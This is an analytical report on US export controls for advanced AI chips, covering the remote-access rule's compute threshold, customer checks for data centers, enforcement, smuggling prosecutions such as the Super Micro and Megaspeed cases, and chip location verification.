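The headquarters test makes the low figure more of a problem. Volvo Cars is based in Gothenburg, but its majority owner is the Chinese group Geely. If Volvo rents 334 B200s from a Swedish data center to train driver-assistance software, the data center's suppliers apparently need an American license to send chips for that purpose. BIS could approve the application, but while reviewing a Swedish car company it would have less time to look for fronts for the Chinese military.

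Whether the threshold is too low depends on what BIS wants to stop. It wrote that it was concerned with computing power for "training or running" advanced models. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the threshold, could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed. The Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights generally applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, so training one would take this customer more than ten years. If BIS cared only about training the most advanced models from scratch, it could have set the threshold several times higher.

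A low threshold makes evasion harder. A Chinese developer that wanted 10,000 B200s without a license would have to spread them over at least 31 unlinked data centers, with no more than 333 in each, and together they would be nearly useless for training one large model. With a threshold ten times higher, it would need only four data centers. And 757 H100s are enough to adapt an existing model or run one for many users, which could matter for cyberattacks and disinformation, which BIS also gave as reasons for the rule. On balance, the threshold is defensible for companies based in China, but BIS could reasonably set a higher one for long-established businesses in allied countries that have a Chinese parent.

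### Renting, selling and Chinese chips

The remote-access rule seems inconsistent with American policy on chip sales. BIS will consider licenses for Chinese companies to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s and keep them in China, where American officials cannot inspect them. A chip in Norway rented to a Chinese company is easier to monitor, and the operator can cut off a customer found to be working for the Chinese military. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology while limiting the danger, renting is arguably better than selling.

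One serious disadvantage of renting, though, is that it can offer Chinese companies better chips than the H200. Without a control on remote access, a Chinese developer could train on B200s in Malaysia and use its H200s at home for less demanding work. BIS might have handled this more neatly by permitting remote use of H200s and restricting stronger chips, but the threshold applies to them all according to their TPP.

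Critics object that limits on American chips push buyers toward Chinese ones, and this applies to limits on remote access too. A data center in Southeast Asia that loses its Chinese customers could install Huawei's Ascend chips and invite them back. For now it would have trouble getting enough of them, and BIS's warning against using them might deter it. While computing power is scarce, it could also rent its Nvidia chips to someone else instead. The limits probably do more to push the Chinese customers toward Huawei, because they have fewer alternatives, but their government was already steering them that way.

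Under case-by-case review, BIS could approve most existing services on condition that operators report what their customers are doing. That would leave the business largely intact and give American officials information about it that they have never had. BIS could also leave applications undecided until the February deadline passes, so operators with large Chinese customers have to plan for both outcomes.

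## What cloud providers must know about their customers

Under the remote-access rule, whether a license is needed depends on who uses a data center's computing power, which the chip seller usually doesn't know. A server dealer in Taiwan, for example, knows the Norwegian data center that orders from it, but only the data center knows which companies rent the servers, and those companies may be working for clients of their own. BIS has made the seller responsible for obtaining this information.

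For most exports, BIS lets a seller rely on what its customer says unless something looks suspicious. The seller may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff not to discuss where a product will end up. What one employee knows can count as the firm's knowledge. BIS now expects a seller of advanced AI chips for a foreign data center to ask about the data center's customers even if nothing looks suspicious.

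### From the customer to the chip seller

Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) of the EAR, a seller that wants to show it lacked "knowledge" of a restricted use must obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone from the restricted countries owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS, quoted in National Law Review, says this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

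If the data center refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that sellers cannot treat a lack of customer information as evidence that they need no license.

If the Norwegian operator wants to order 5,000 H100s from the Taiwanese dealer, it first has to question its own customers. Legal 500 suggests finding out who signs the contract, who benefits from the work, where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and whether an intermediary is acting for someone else. Katten recommends written statements about how customers will use the chips, including for training models, and contracts that forbid resale and restricted uses. The operator should also have the right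 to audit a customer, suspend its service or end the contract. Older contracts may lack these terms, so the operator may have to renegotiate them, and its customers may have to renegotiate with their own clients.

The operator then has to track how much computing power each group of related customers uses across its linked sites. Checking ownership only at the start is not enough, because a customer that was independent when it signed a three-year contract could have a Chinese parent a year later. The contract should also require customers to report changes of ownership.

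What the operator must pass on to the dealer is less clear. Note 3 calls for "sufficient information" about the checks, which does not obviously mean a list of customers. Many operators would hesitate to give one to a dealer that also supplies their competitors. But if the operator sent only a letter confirming that it checks its customers, the dealer would learn almost nothing. As a reasonable compromise, the operator could provide its written procedures, the total computing power it supplies to companies with ties to the restricted countries, and an auditor's confirmation of both.

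When the dealer ships without a license, it must warn the operator about restricted uses. The warning must also tell the operator to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers. The dealer must keep a record of the warning, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

For a shipment to Norway, BIS apparently sees the customer checks only if it asks for them or the dealer applies for a license. For recommender systems, it requires an upfront report that identifies the restricted-country company and states the computing power supplied and the checks performed.

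Some data centers only provide space, electricity and cooling for servers that their tenants own. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that such landlords can no longer assume export controls don't concern them. It advises them to know which chips are in the building, who owns them, who can use them, including any subtenants, and for what purpose. Lenders may soon ask the same questions, since Katten advises them to make breaches of the export rules a possible ground for default.

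### Warning signs

When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on how to spot buyers that might divert chips. In general terms, its warning signs, or "red flags", include:

- a buyer that started ordering advanced AI chips only after the controls of October 2022;
- a company whose address, owners or line of business do not fit the order;
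- a buyer that is evasive about where the chips will go or who will use them;
- a data center that cannot show it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips.

Under BIS's separate policy statement on AI training, supplying chips to a data center that will train models for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country is itself a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

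A red flag does not forbid a sale, but the seller has to investigate and decide whether the explanation is good enough. Honest companies will raise some of these flags. A cloud company founded in 2024 cannot have bought chips before October 2022, and many new AI companies have little business history. A shortage of power or cooling is harder to explain. At full load, 5,000 H100s draw about 3.5 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. If the building has a 2-megawatt connection, at least some of the chips are probably going somewhere else.

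Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) advises chip companies to update their policies to reflect the guidance, because BIS could treat a failure to do so as an aggravating factor when setting penalties in a later case. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) notes that BIS may also add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military intelligence in an embargoed country, even if the company broke no rule.

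### A Singapore company with a Chinese investor

Suppose a Singapore software company wants to rent 1,000 H100s, enough to exceed the threshold, from the Norwegian data center. It has an office in Singapore, a local bank account and two Singaporean founders. A Singapore holding company owns all its shares.

The founders own 60% of the holding company, and an investment company in the Cayman Islands owns the other 40%. When the data center asks who owns the Cayman company, it learns that a technology group in Hangzhou has 75% and an investor in Dubai has 25%. The Hangzhou group's indirect share of the Singapore company is therefore:

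40% × 75% = 30%

The founders own most of the company, but the Hangzhou group controls it because it can choose the majority of the board. The group controls the Cayman company, which can appoint three of the holding company's five directors under a shareholders' agreement. The share register does not show this right, so a data center that checked only the register would presume that the founders run the company. The data center has to ask for the agreement or a signed statement of its terms.

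The Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended in November 2025, would not have covered this company automatically even if the Hangzhou group had been on the Entity List. According to Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025), the rule counts only ownership of 50% or more. It treats shared directors and large minority stakes only as red flags. Note 3 treats control the same as ownership, so the data center has to record the connection with the Hangzhou group and tell the dealer about it.

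Whether the dealer needs a license is less certain. The license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while Note 3 describes the checks. Holland & Knight thinks the note adopts a broad reading of "ultimate parent" that takes control into account. If so, the Hangzhou group is the parent, and the dealer needs a license to ship chips for this customer. A careful dealer would apply for one or ask BIS before shipping.

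In the reverse case, the Hangzhou group might own 60% of the holding company through non-voting shares, leaving the founders in control. The company would then be Chinese under an ownership test but Singaporean under a control test. BIS could settle both cases by stating whether shares or votes determine the ultimate parent, and what happens when they indicate different countries.

Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describe a duty to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control". Read literally, this would include very small stakes, such as a Chinese insurer's 1% of a listed Japanese company, even though the insurer is not the company's parent. Banks often use a 25% cutoff to identify a company's owners. A similar cutoff would make the checks manageable and still catch the Hangzhou group's 30%, but the data center would have to ask about control separately, since an investor with 10% of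 the shares can hold a majority of board seats.

### What a provider can see

Researchers had proposed customer checks for cloud providers well before BIS required them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim borrowed the idea from banks, which verify who their clients are. They argued that controlling access to rented chips can be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut it off at any time. They wanted the threshold for these checks to change with the technology, so that the checks would affect developers of the most advanced models but few other customers.

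*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) concludes that, without reading confidential data, providers largely already have information that can indicate whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power it has used.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and company registers | The legal customer and its declared owners | Hidden owners, and clients the customer works for |
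| Payments | Who pays, and from which bank | Whether the payer is acting for someone else |
| Chip-hours | The most computation the customer could have done | What the customer computed, and why |
| Network traffic | Patterns typical of training or of serving users | The content, and the real location of a disguised login |

Chip-hours are the most reliable of these because the provider needs them for billing. If the Singapore company runs its 1,000 H100s for 90 days, it uses 2.16 million chip-hours. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The provider can therefore rule out a much larger training run on these chips without looking at the customer's data, although the customer could be running another part of the job elsewhere.

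Network traffic is harder to interpret. Training makes thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, while a chatbot receives many small requests whose number rises and falls during the day. But some workloads look like a mixture of the two, and a customer can generate extra traffic to mislead the provider.

The provider cannot tell from these records whether the Singapore company is training a model for itself or for a client in Shenzhen. To find out from the machines, it would have to read the customer's code, files or messages, which the customer may encrypt and the contract may protect. Even then, the provider might not learn what the model is for, because an image-recognition model that inspects circuit boards can look much like one that guides missiles.

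For the remote-access rule, a provider can calculate the computing power it has rented out by multiplying the number of chips by the TPP of each. The threshold is the same whether the customer is training or running a model, though the difference can matter for the recommender exemption. The provider most needs to know who controls the customer and whom the customer works for. This is harder to establish, and the provider must rely mainly on documents and honest answers.

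### The 2024 proposal for American cloud companies

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain AI training runs. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using rented American servers, and President Biden issued the second, on the safe development of AI, in 2023.

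The proposal would have required each provider to run a "Customer Identification Program". Providers would have had to identify the real owners behind all their accounts, including American ones, carry out further checks on foreign customers, and report to the government on their foreign customer base. They would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The proposal covered free trials as well as paid services and, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), both shared machines and servers dedicated to one client.

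The identification duty had no minimum amount of computing power. The reporting duty applied when a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce Department, but Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, on a large cluster in one data center. The Singapore company's 90 days of work would come to about 3% of the threshold. Reaching it in 90 days at the same efficiency would take about 32,500 H100s.

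Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and the department does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports. The customer-identification duty came from the 2021 order, so the department could still adopt it.

| | Remote-access rule | January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force as an interim final rule | Proposed, apparently never adopted |
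| Who has duties | Anyone who ships advanced AI chips to a foreign data center or changes their use there | American cloud providers and, through them, their foreign resellers |
| Customers of concern | Companies from the restricted countries | Foreign customers from any country |
| Data centers in the United States | Not covered | Covered |
| Threshold | Capacity of more than 12,000,000 TPP | None for identification; provisionally 10²⁶ operations for training reports |
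| Consequence | The supplier or operator needs a license | The provider identifies and reports |

The proposal applied to services provided by American companies, wherever the chips were, so it was not an export control. If a Beijing company rented 50,000 H100s in Ohio, the provider would have had to identify it and report any training run that was large enough, but could normally have kept serving it. The department could have restricted particular customers or countries only if it had reasonable grounds to find that they were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity.

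BIS left data centers in the United States out of the remote-access rule, so a revised version of the proposal could cover them without banning any business. The original proposal was too broad, because checking the owners behind every free trial would cost a great deal and give officials little information about advanced AI. Requiring checks only above a minimum amount of computing power, such as the remote-access rule's 12,000,000 TPP, would exclude nearly all of those accounts, but officials more worried about hacking than about AI training would lose information they wanted.

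### Limits of the checks

Resellers can hide the final user. A data center might rent 2,000 H100s to a broker that divides them among clients it will not name. Katten lists opaque resellers as a sign that a data center may need a license even in an allied country. The data center can forbid resale or require the broker to disclose its clients, but the broker may fear losing those clients to the data center. An independent auditor could solve this by examining the names and reporting only the computing power that goes to restricted-country companies. This works with one broker, but in a chain of three, the auditor would need access to the records of all three.

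Nominee owners, who are registered as the owners of shares that belong to someone else, are harder to deal with. In the Singapore case, a friend of the founders could hold the Cayman company's 40% for the Hangzhou group, and every document might look correct. The data center can require signed statements about ownership and compare them with payments and logins. If the statements prove false, it at least has grounds to end the contract. The time of day when the customer logs in would not help, because Singapore and Hangzhou are in the same time zone. A careful front would probably pass these checks, though each extra layer of ownership costs money and involves people who might reveal the arrangement.

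European data protection law limits what a data center can pass on about individual owners and directors. A Finnish data center could not justify sharing this information as a "legal obligation", because the obligation must come from the EU or a member state, not the United States. It could argue that it has a legitimate interest in obtaining chips lawfully, and it can reduce the problem by giving the dealer the result of a check instead of copies of passports. BIS would help by confirming that such summaries count as "sufficient information".

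A Chinese parent company may refuse to answer. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, and a company in Hangzhou might cite it even when the request comes from a data center. The data center can turn the customer away, but another Chinese law lets companies sue those who carry out foreign sanctions against them. The risk of being sued is serious for a global cloud company but small for an operator with no business in China. The dealer's practical alternative is to apply for a license and say what information the customer withheld.

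The cost objection is strongest for small operators, which may have no compliance staff and may have to pay for ownership searches in several countries. Many could meet the purpose of the new control with a much simpler check. A data center with only 700 H100s cannot exceed the threshold unless it is linked to other sites. The older headquarters control has no minimum size, but a remote user matters under it only if that user takes more than half of the computing power, and a data center can have only one such user. BIS could therefore let small, unlinked data centers prove their size and investigate only their largest customer, unless a red flag gives them reason to look further.

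## How the conditions are enforced

Sellers and data centers collect most of the information about who uses advanced AI chips, so BIS depends heavily on the companies it regulates. It checks their reports by comparing records, sending officers to some sites and investigating suspicious deals. BIS can penalize violations, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

### Reports and records

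Companies that export, reexport or transfer controlled items generally have to keep records of each deal for five years and show them to BIS on request. Some conditions also require regular reports, such as the monthly reports on sales to American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries.

Records are most useful when BIS can compare two accounts of the same chips. If a manufacturer's books show 8,000 chips going to a dealer, and the dealer reports selling 5,000, officials can ask where the other 3,000 are. But they would find no discrepancy if the dealer sold all 8,000 to a front company and recorded the sale accurately.

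False documents are common in smuggling cases. Prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, of using them to send servers to China through third countries (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). But a false document can also help investigators, because it shows what someone claimed and when. A former senior BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that investigators build their cases from paperwork, end-use checks and knowledge of how chips move through the supply chain.

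### End-use checks

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. It uses pre-license checks to determine before shipment whether the buyer is genuine, and post-shipment verifications to determine whether the goods arrived and the buyer is using them as promised.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how the second kind works. Specialists in the United States use shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports to pick out risky shipments. An export control officer stationed abroad then visits the buyer. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or, if the officer could not complete the check, "unverified". If the result is unfavorable or unverified, the specialists should put the buyer on a watch list or refer the case to BIS's agents.

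An officer needs the host government's cooperation to carry out a check. If a check does not take place within 60 days, an October 2022 policy lets BIS put the company on its Unverified List, and start moving it to the Entity List after another 60 days. Kurland (2024), then a BIS enforcement official, testified that BIS added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List in 2023 because they had failed to schedule timely checks.

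BIS carried out 174 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, down from 238 the year before. Companies exported about 1.79 million items there in 2024, so BIS checked roughly one in 10,300. These figures cover all goods, and AI chips are a small part of them.

The auditors were more concerned about what happened after BIS selected a shipment to check. Of the 642 verifications from fiscal years 2020 through 2024, 99 were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. The other 76 had passed BIS's deadlines, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks to the watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the bureau's case-tracking software sends no reminders. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

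The 23 missed checks covered goods worth only $1.75 million, less than the price of seven AI servers. The weakness in management matters more than the sum, because hiring more officers will achieve little if nobody acts on their reports.

One visit can cover thousands of AI chips, so the low rate of checks is less alarming for them than it looks. If foreign data centers held a million H100s, with 10,000 at each site, officers could visit all 100 sites in a year. With only 100 chips at each site, there would be 10,000 sites, and BIS would have to choose a small sample. No public list shows how many such sites exist. Nvidia has spoken of "millions of controlled GPUs" in businesses, homes and schools, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025).

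### Staff and money

The whole bureau had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO. Few of its staff work abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg once reported 11 export control officers in nine locations, including new posts in Taiwan and Finland.

Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Mondaq puts the new total at $235 million and reports that BIS requested $450 million for 2027. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad. If the earlier count of 11 officers still holds, their number would more than quadruple.

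BIS's enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal year 2025. In a case described below, prosecutors allege that one front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, nearly 29 times that amount.

### From investigation to penalty

Investigations can begin with a failed check, a bank's report or a tip. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to encourage tips by paying whistleblowers, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill was not yet law at that point.

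BIS can act before anyone proves a crime. It can revoke a license, which stops future shipments but does not recover the chips already delivered. It can also put a company on the Entity List, or issue an order barring a person from taking part in American exports. These measures matter much more to a data center operator that needs more chips than to a shell company, whose owners can abandon it and register another.

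BIS can also impose fines without going to court. The maximum is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so for most AI servers the limit is twice the transaction value. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, said in February 2026 that such penalties were too low to deter violators. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that enforcement still brought in $192 million in penalties in fiscal year 2025, and more than $81 million in criminal forfeitures.

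Black-market prices support Peters's argument. In October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking $900,000 for an eight-H200 server. A smuggler who had bought one for $300,000 would make $600,000 before costs by selling at that price. If BIS based the fine on the purchase price, the maximum fine would also be $600,000, which would cancel the profit only if BIS caught every shipment. If BIS used the Chinese price, the maximum would be $1.8 million, and the smuggler would lose money on average only if the chance of paying the fine was above one in three.

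Prison is therefore the stronger deterrent. A person who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Actual sentences can be far shorter. Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*, reports that a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips.

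Bigger companies have paid the largest civil penalties, but for other products. Seagate, which makes disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, paid $252 million in February 2026, according to Sayari's *2026 Export Control Priorities* (2026).

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

The biggest case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors,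 and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection.

Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant. The company said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers did not know of the alleged scheme to divert AI servers, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

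An inspector who only counts servers can be fooled by non-working replicas. Switching on a few randomly chosen machines would work much better. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing seven would fail to find one less than 1% of the time. If a tenth were replicas, the inspector would need to test 44 for the same confidence.

Sellers stopped another scheme before any chips shipped. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three men used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers for about $170 million. The seller noticed that the emails included a man whose company was in China but nobody from the supposed Thai buyer. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the user in Thailand, and the sale collapsed.

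In the investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Officials seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Two other men charged in the case pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

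Smaller groups use similar methods. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a Florida company that claimed to deal in real estate but never did. It allegedly bought chips for shipment through Malaysia and Thailand.

| Announced | Defendants | What prosecutors allege | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
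| August 2025 | Geng and Yang | Exports of graphics chips through their firm, ALX Solutions, from 2022 to 2025 (Justice Department) | Charged |
| November 2025 | Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s exported; two later shipments stopped; $3.89 million received from China | Charged |
| December 2025 | Hsu, his company Hao Global, Yuan and Gong | At least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty |
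| March 2026 | Liaw, Chang and Sun | $2.5 billion worth of servers bought; at least $510 million worth diverted in weeks | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang has not appeared in court |
| March 2026 | Zheng, Kelly and English | Attempted purchase of 750 servers | Charged; sale never completed |
| October 2026 | Lui | More than $300 million worth of servers sent to China | Charged |

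In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration, according to the Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. The table also lists 17 defendants if Hao Global counts as one. Apart from the guilty pleas, the charges remain allegations.

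### The Megaspeed investigation

The best-known investigation, into the Singapore company Megaspeed, had produced no announced charges by mid-November 2026. Megaspeed, which bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Under the headquarters test, if its ultimate parent was still Chinese when Megaspeed bought the chips, its suppliers needed licenses even for data centers in Malaysia.

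UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that in September 2024 American officials visited a Malaysian data center run by a Megaspeed subsidiary and found some chips still in boxes. The officials suspected that the chips might be going to China but had no conclusive evidence, and a data center installing its servers in stages would also have chips in boxes. According to the same summary, Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders, and that it had found no evidence of diversion. Megaspeed said it fully complied with American rules.

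The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on November 17, 2026, summarized in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

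By then, press reports of a relationship between her and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had turned the investigation into a political scandal. Some American officials suspected that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. MeriTalk, citing CNN, reports that others disagreed about the evidence and that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Even if Chinese intelligence had recruited her, that would not show that Megaspeed had sent chips to China.

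Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. A criminal case can reasonably take more than 17 months after an inspection, especially when the evidence is in several countries. But BIS can put a company on the Entity List on much less evidence than a jury needs. Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed had part of the effect of a listing, but only for Nvidia's own sales.

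### How many chips reach China illegally?

In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China. It concluded that smugglers had probably moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers worked from public evidence and had to judge how much smuggling that evidence missed.

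A Financial Times investigation, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025. In the Lui case, Lui bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), or about $35,000 per chip at eight chips per server. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 28,000 chips, or 114,000 over a year at the same rate. The number would be lower if the Financial Times used Chinese resale prices or if many of the chips were newer models.

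At $35,000 a chip, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy about 14,500 H100s, or fewer of the newer B200s. If the allegation is right, one group moved roughly as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as the think tank's lowest estimate for all of 2024. The true number for 2024 was therefore probably well above 10,000. Neither this case nor the newspaper's figure is much help in estimating the top of the range.

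In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The guilty pleas of Hsu and Sun have since made that claim outdated. Nvidia now stresses its cooperation with law enforcement and calls smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Smugglers willing to pay several times the American price apparently still expect to profit.

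### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification would let a chipmaker or BIS check whether a chip is near its declared site without sending anyone there. In the method Transformer describes, a trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which proves its identity, and the server times the exchange.

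No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The response time therefore sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 300 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels both ways. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from a landmark server in Singapore. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 900 kilometers from the server. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from the server, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the real distance is usually much less than the calculated maximum.

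A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because the chip may be in China or the local network may be busy. At 30 milliseconds, the maximum distance is 4,500 kilometers, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and much of China. Repeating the test and using several servers helps, because the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the distance.

The method works less well near China's borders. Bangkok is about 830 kilometers from the nearest part of China, so a chip would have to reply to a server there within about 5.5 milliseconds to show that it isn't in China. Checking a chip in northern Thailand would require a closer server.

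A chip that is switched off or offline cannot reply, and someone who extracted its secret key could make another machine answer in its place. More importantly, the test does not identify who is using the chip, so a chip in Johor would pass even if a company in Beijing rented it all year.

Engineers have already demonstrated the technique on H100s. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own software to estimate which country a chip is in, partly from communication delays, and planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so an honest operator might use it to prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not.

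### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification in advanced chips before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

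The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defense bill along with the AI Overwatch Act, Eastland reported. The defense bill had not yet passed, so the requirement was still a proposal. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the department 180 days to impose the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. If the final text keeps that deadline, it could begin in mid-2027.

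Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argue that if BIS could tell where the chips went, it could approve more exports and concentrate its inspectors on suspicious sites. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that mandatory location features would create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit. Software that signs replies with a key already on the chip gives hackers less to attack than a tracking device or a remote off switch would, but flaws in it could still expose a data center.

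The former BIS agent raised the more practical problem that companies and BIS would waste time on false alarms. If a million chips took the test each month and 0.1% gave suspicious replies, BIS would receive 1,000 alerts. It could investigate only when many chips at one site failed repeatedly. The smuggler's shipment of several thousand chips would still stand out, but a handful in a suitcase might not.

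A requirement that applies at export would also not cover chips already abroad, unless chipmakers could add the feature through software updates. Replacing those chips with compliant ones would take years.

### Enforcement by Malaysia and Singapore

Host governments can search a warehouse or arrest its owner, which American officers cannot do there. Malaysia's permit requirement, in force since July 2025, allows its authorities to penalize anyone who sends American AI chips onward without notifying the government, whether or not BIS finds out.

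In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a data center uses far less power than its reported chips need, it has either left them idle or sent them elsewhere.

Singapore has relied on its fraud law. In 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, reportedly over servers that might have ended up with the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. A buyer who lies to a server manufacturer about the final destination can be charged with fraud even if Singapore does not forbid the shipment. But the law doesn't help against a manufacturer's employee who knows the true destination and sells anyway.

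Taiwan has also begun to prosecute. In September 2026 it indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

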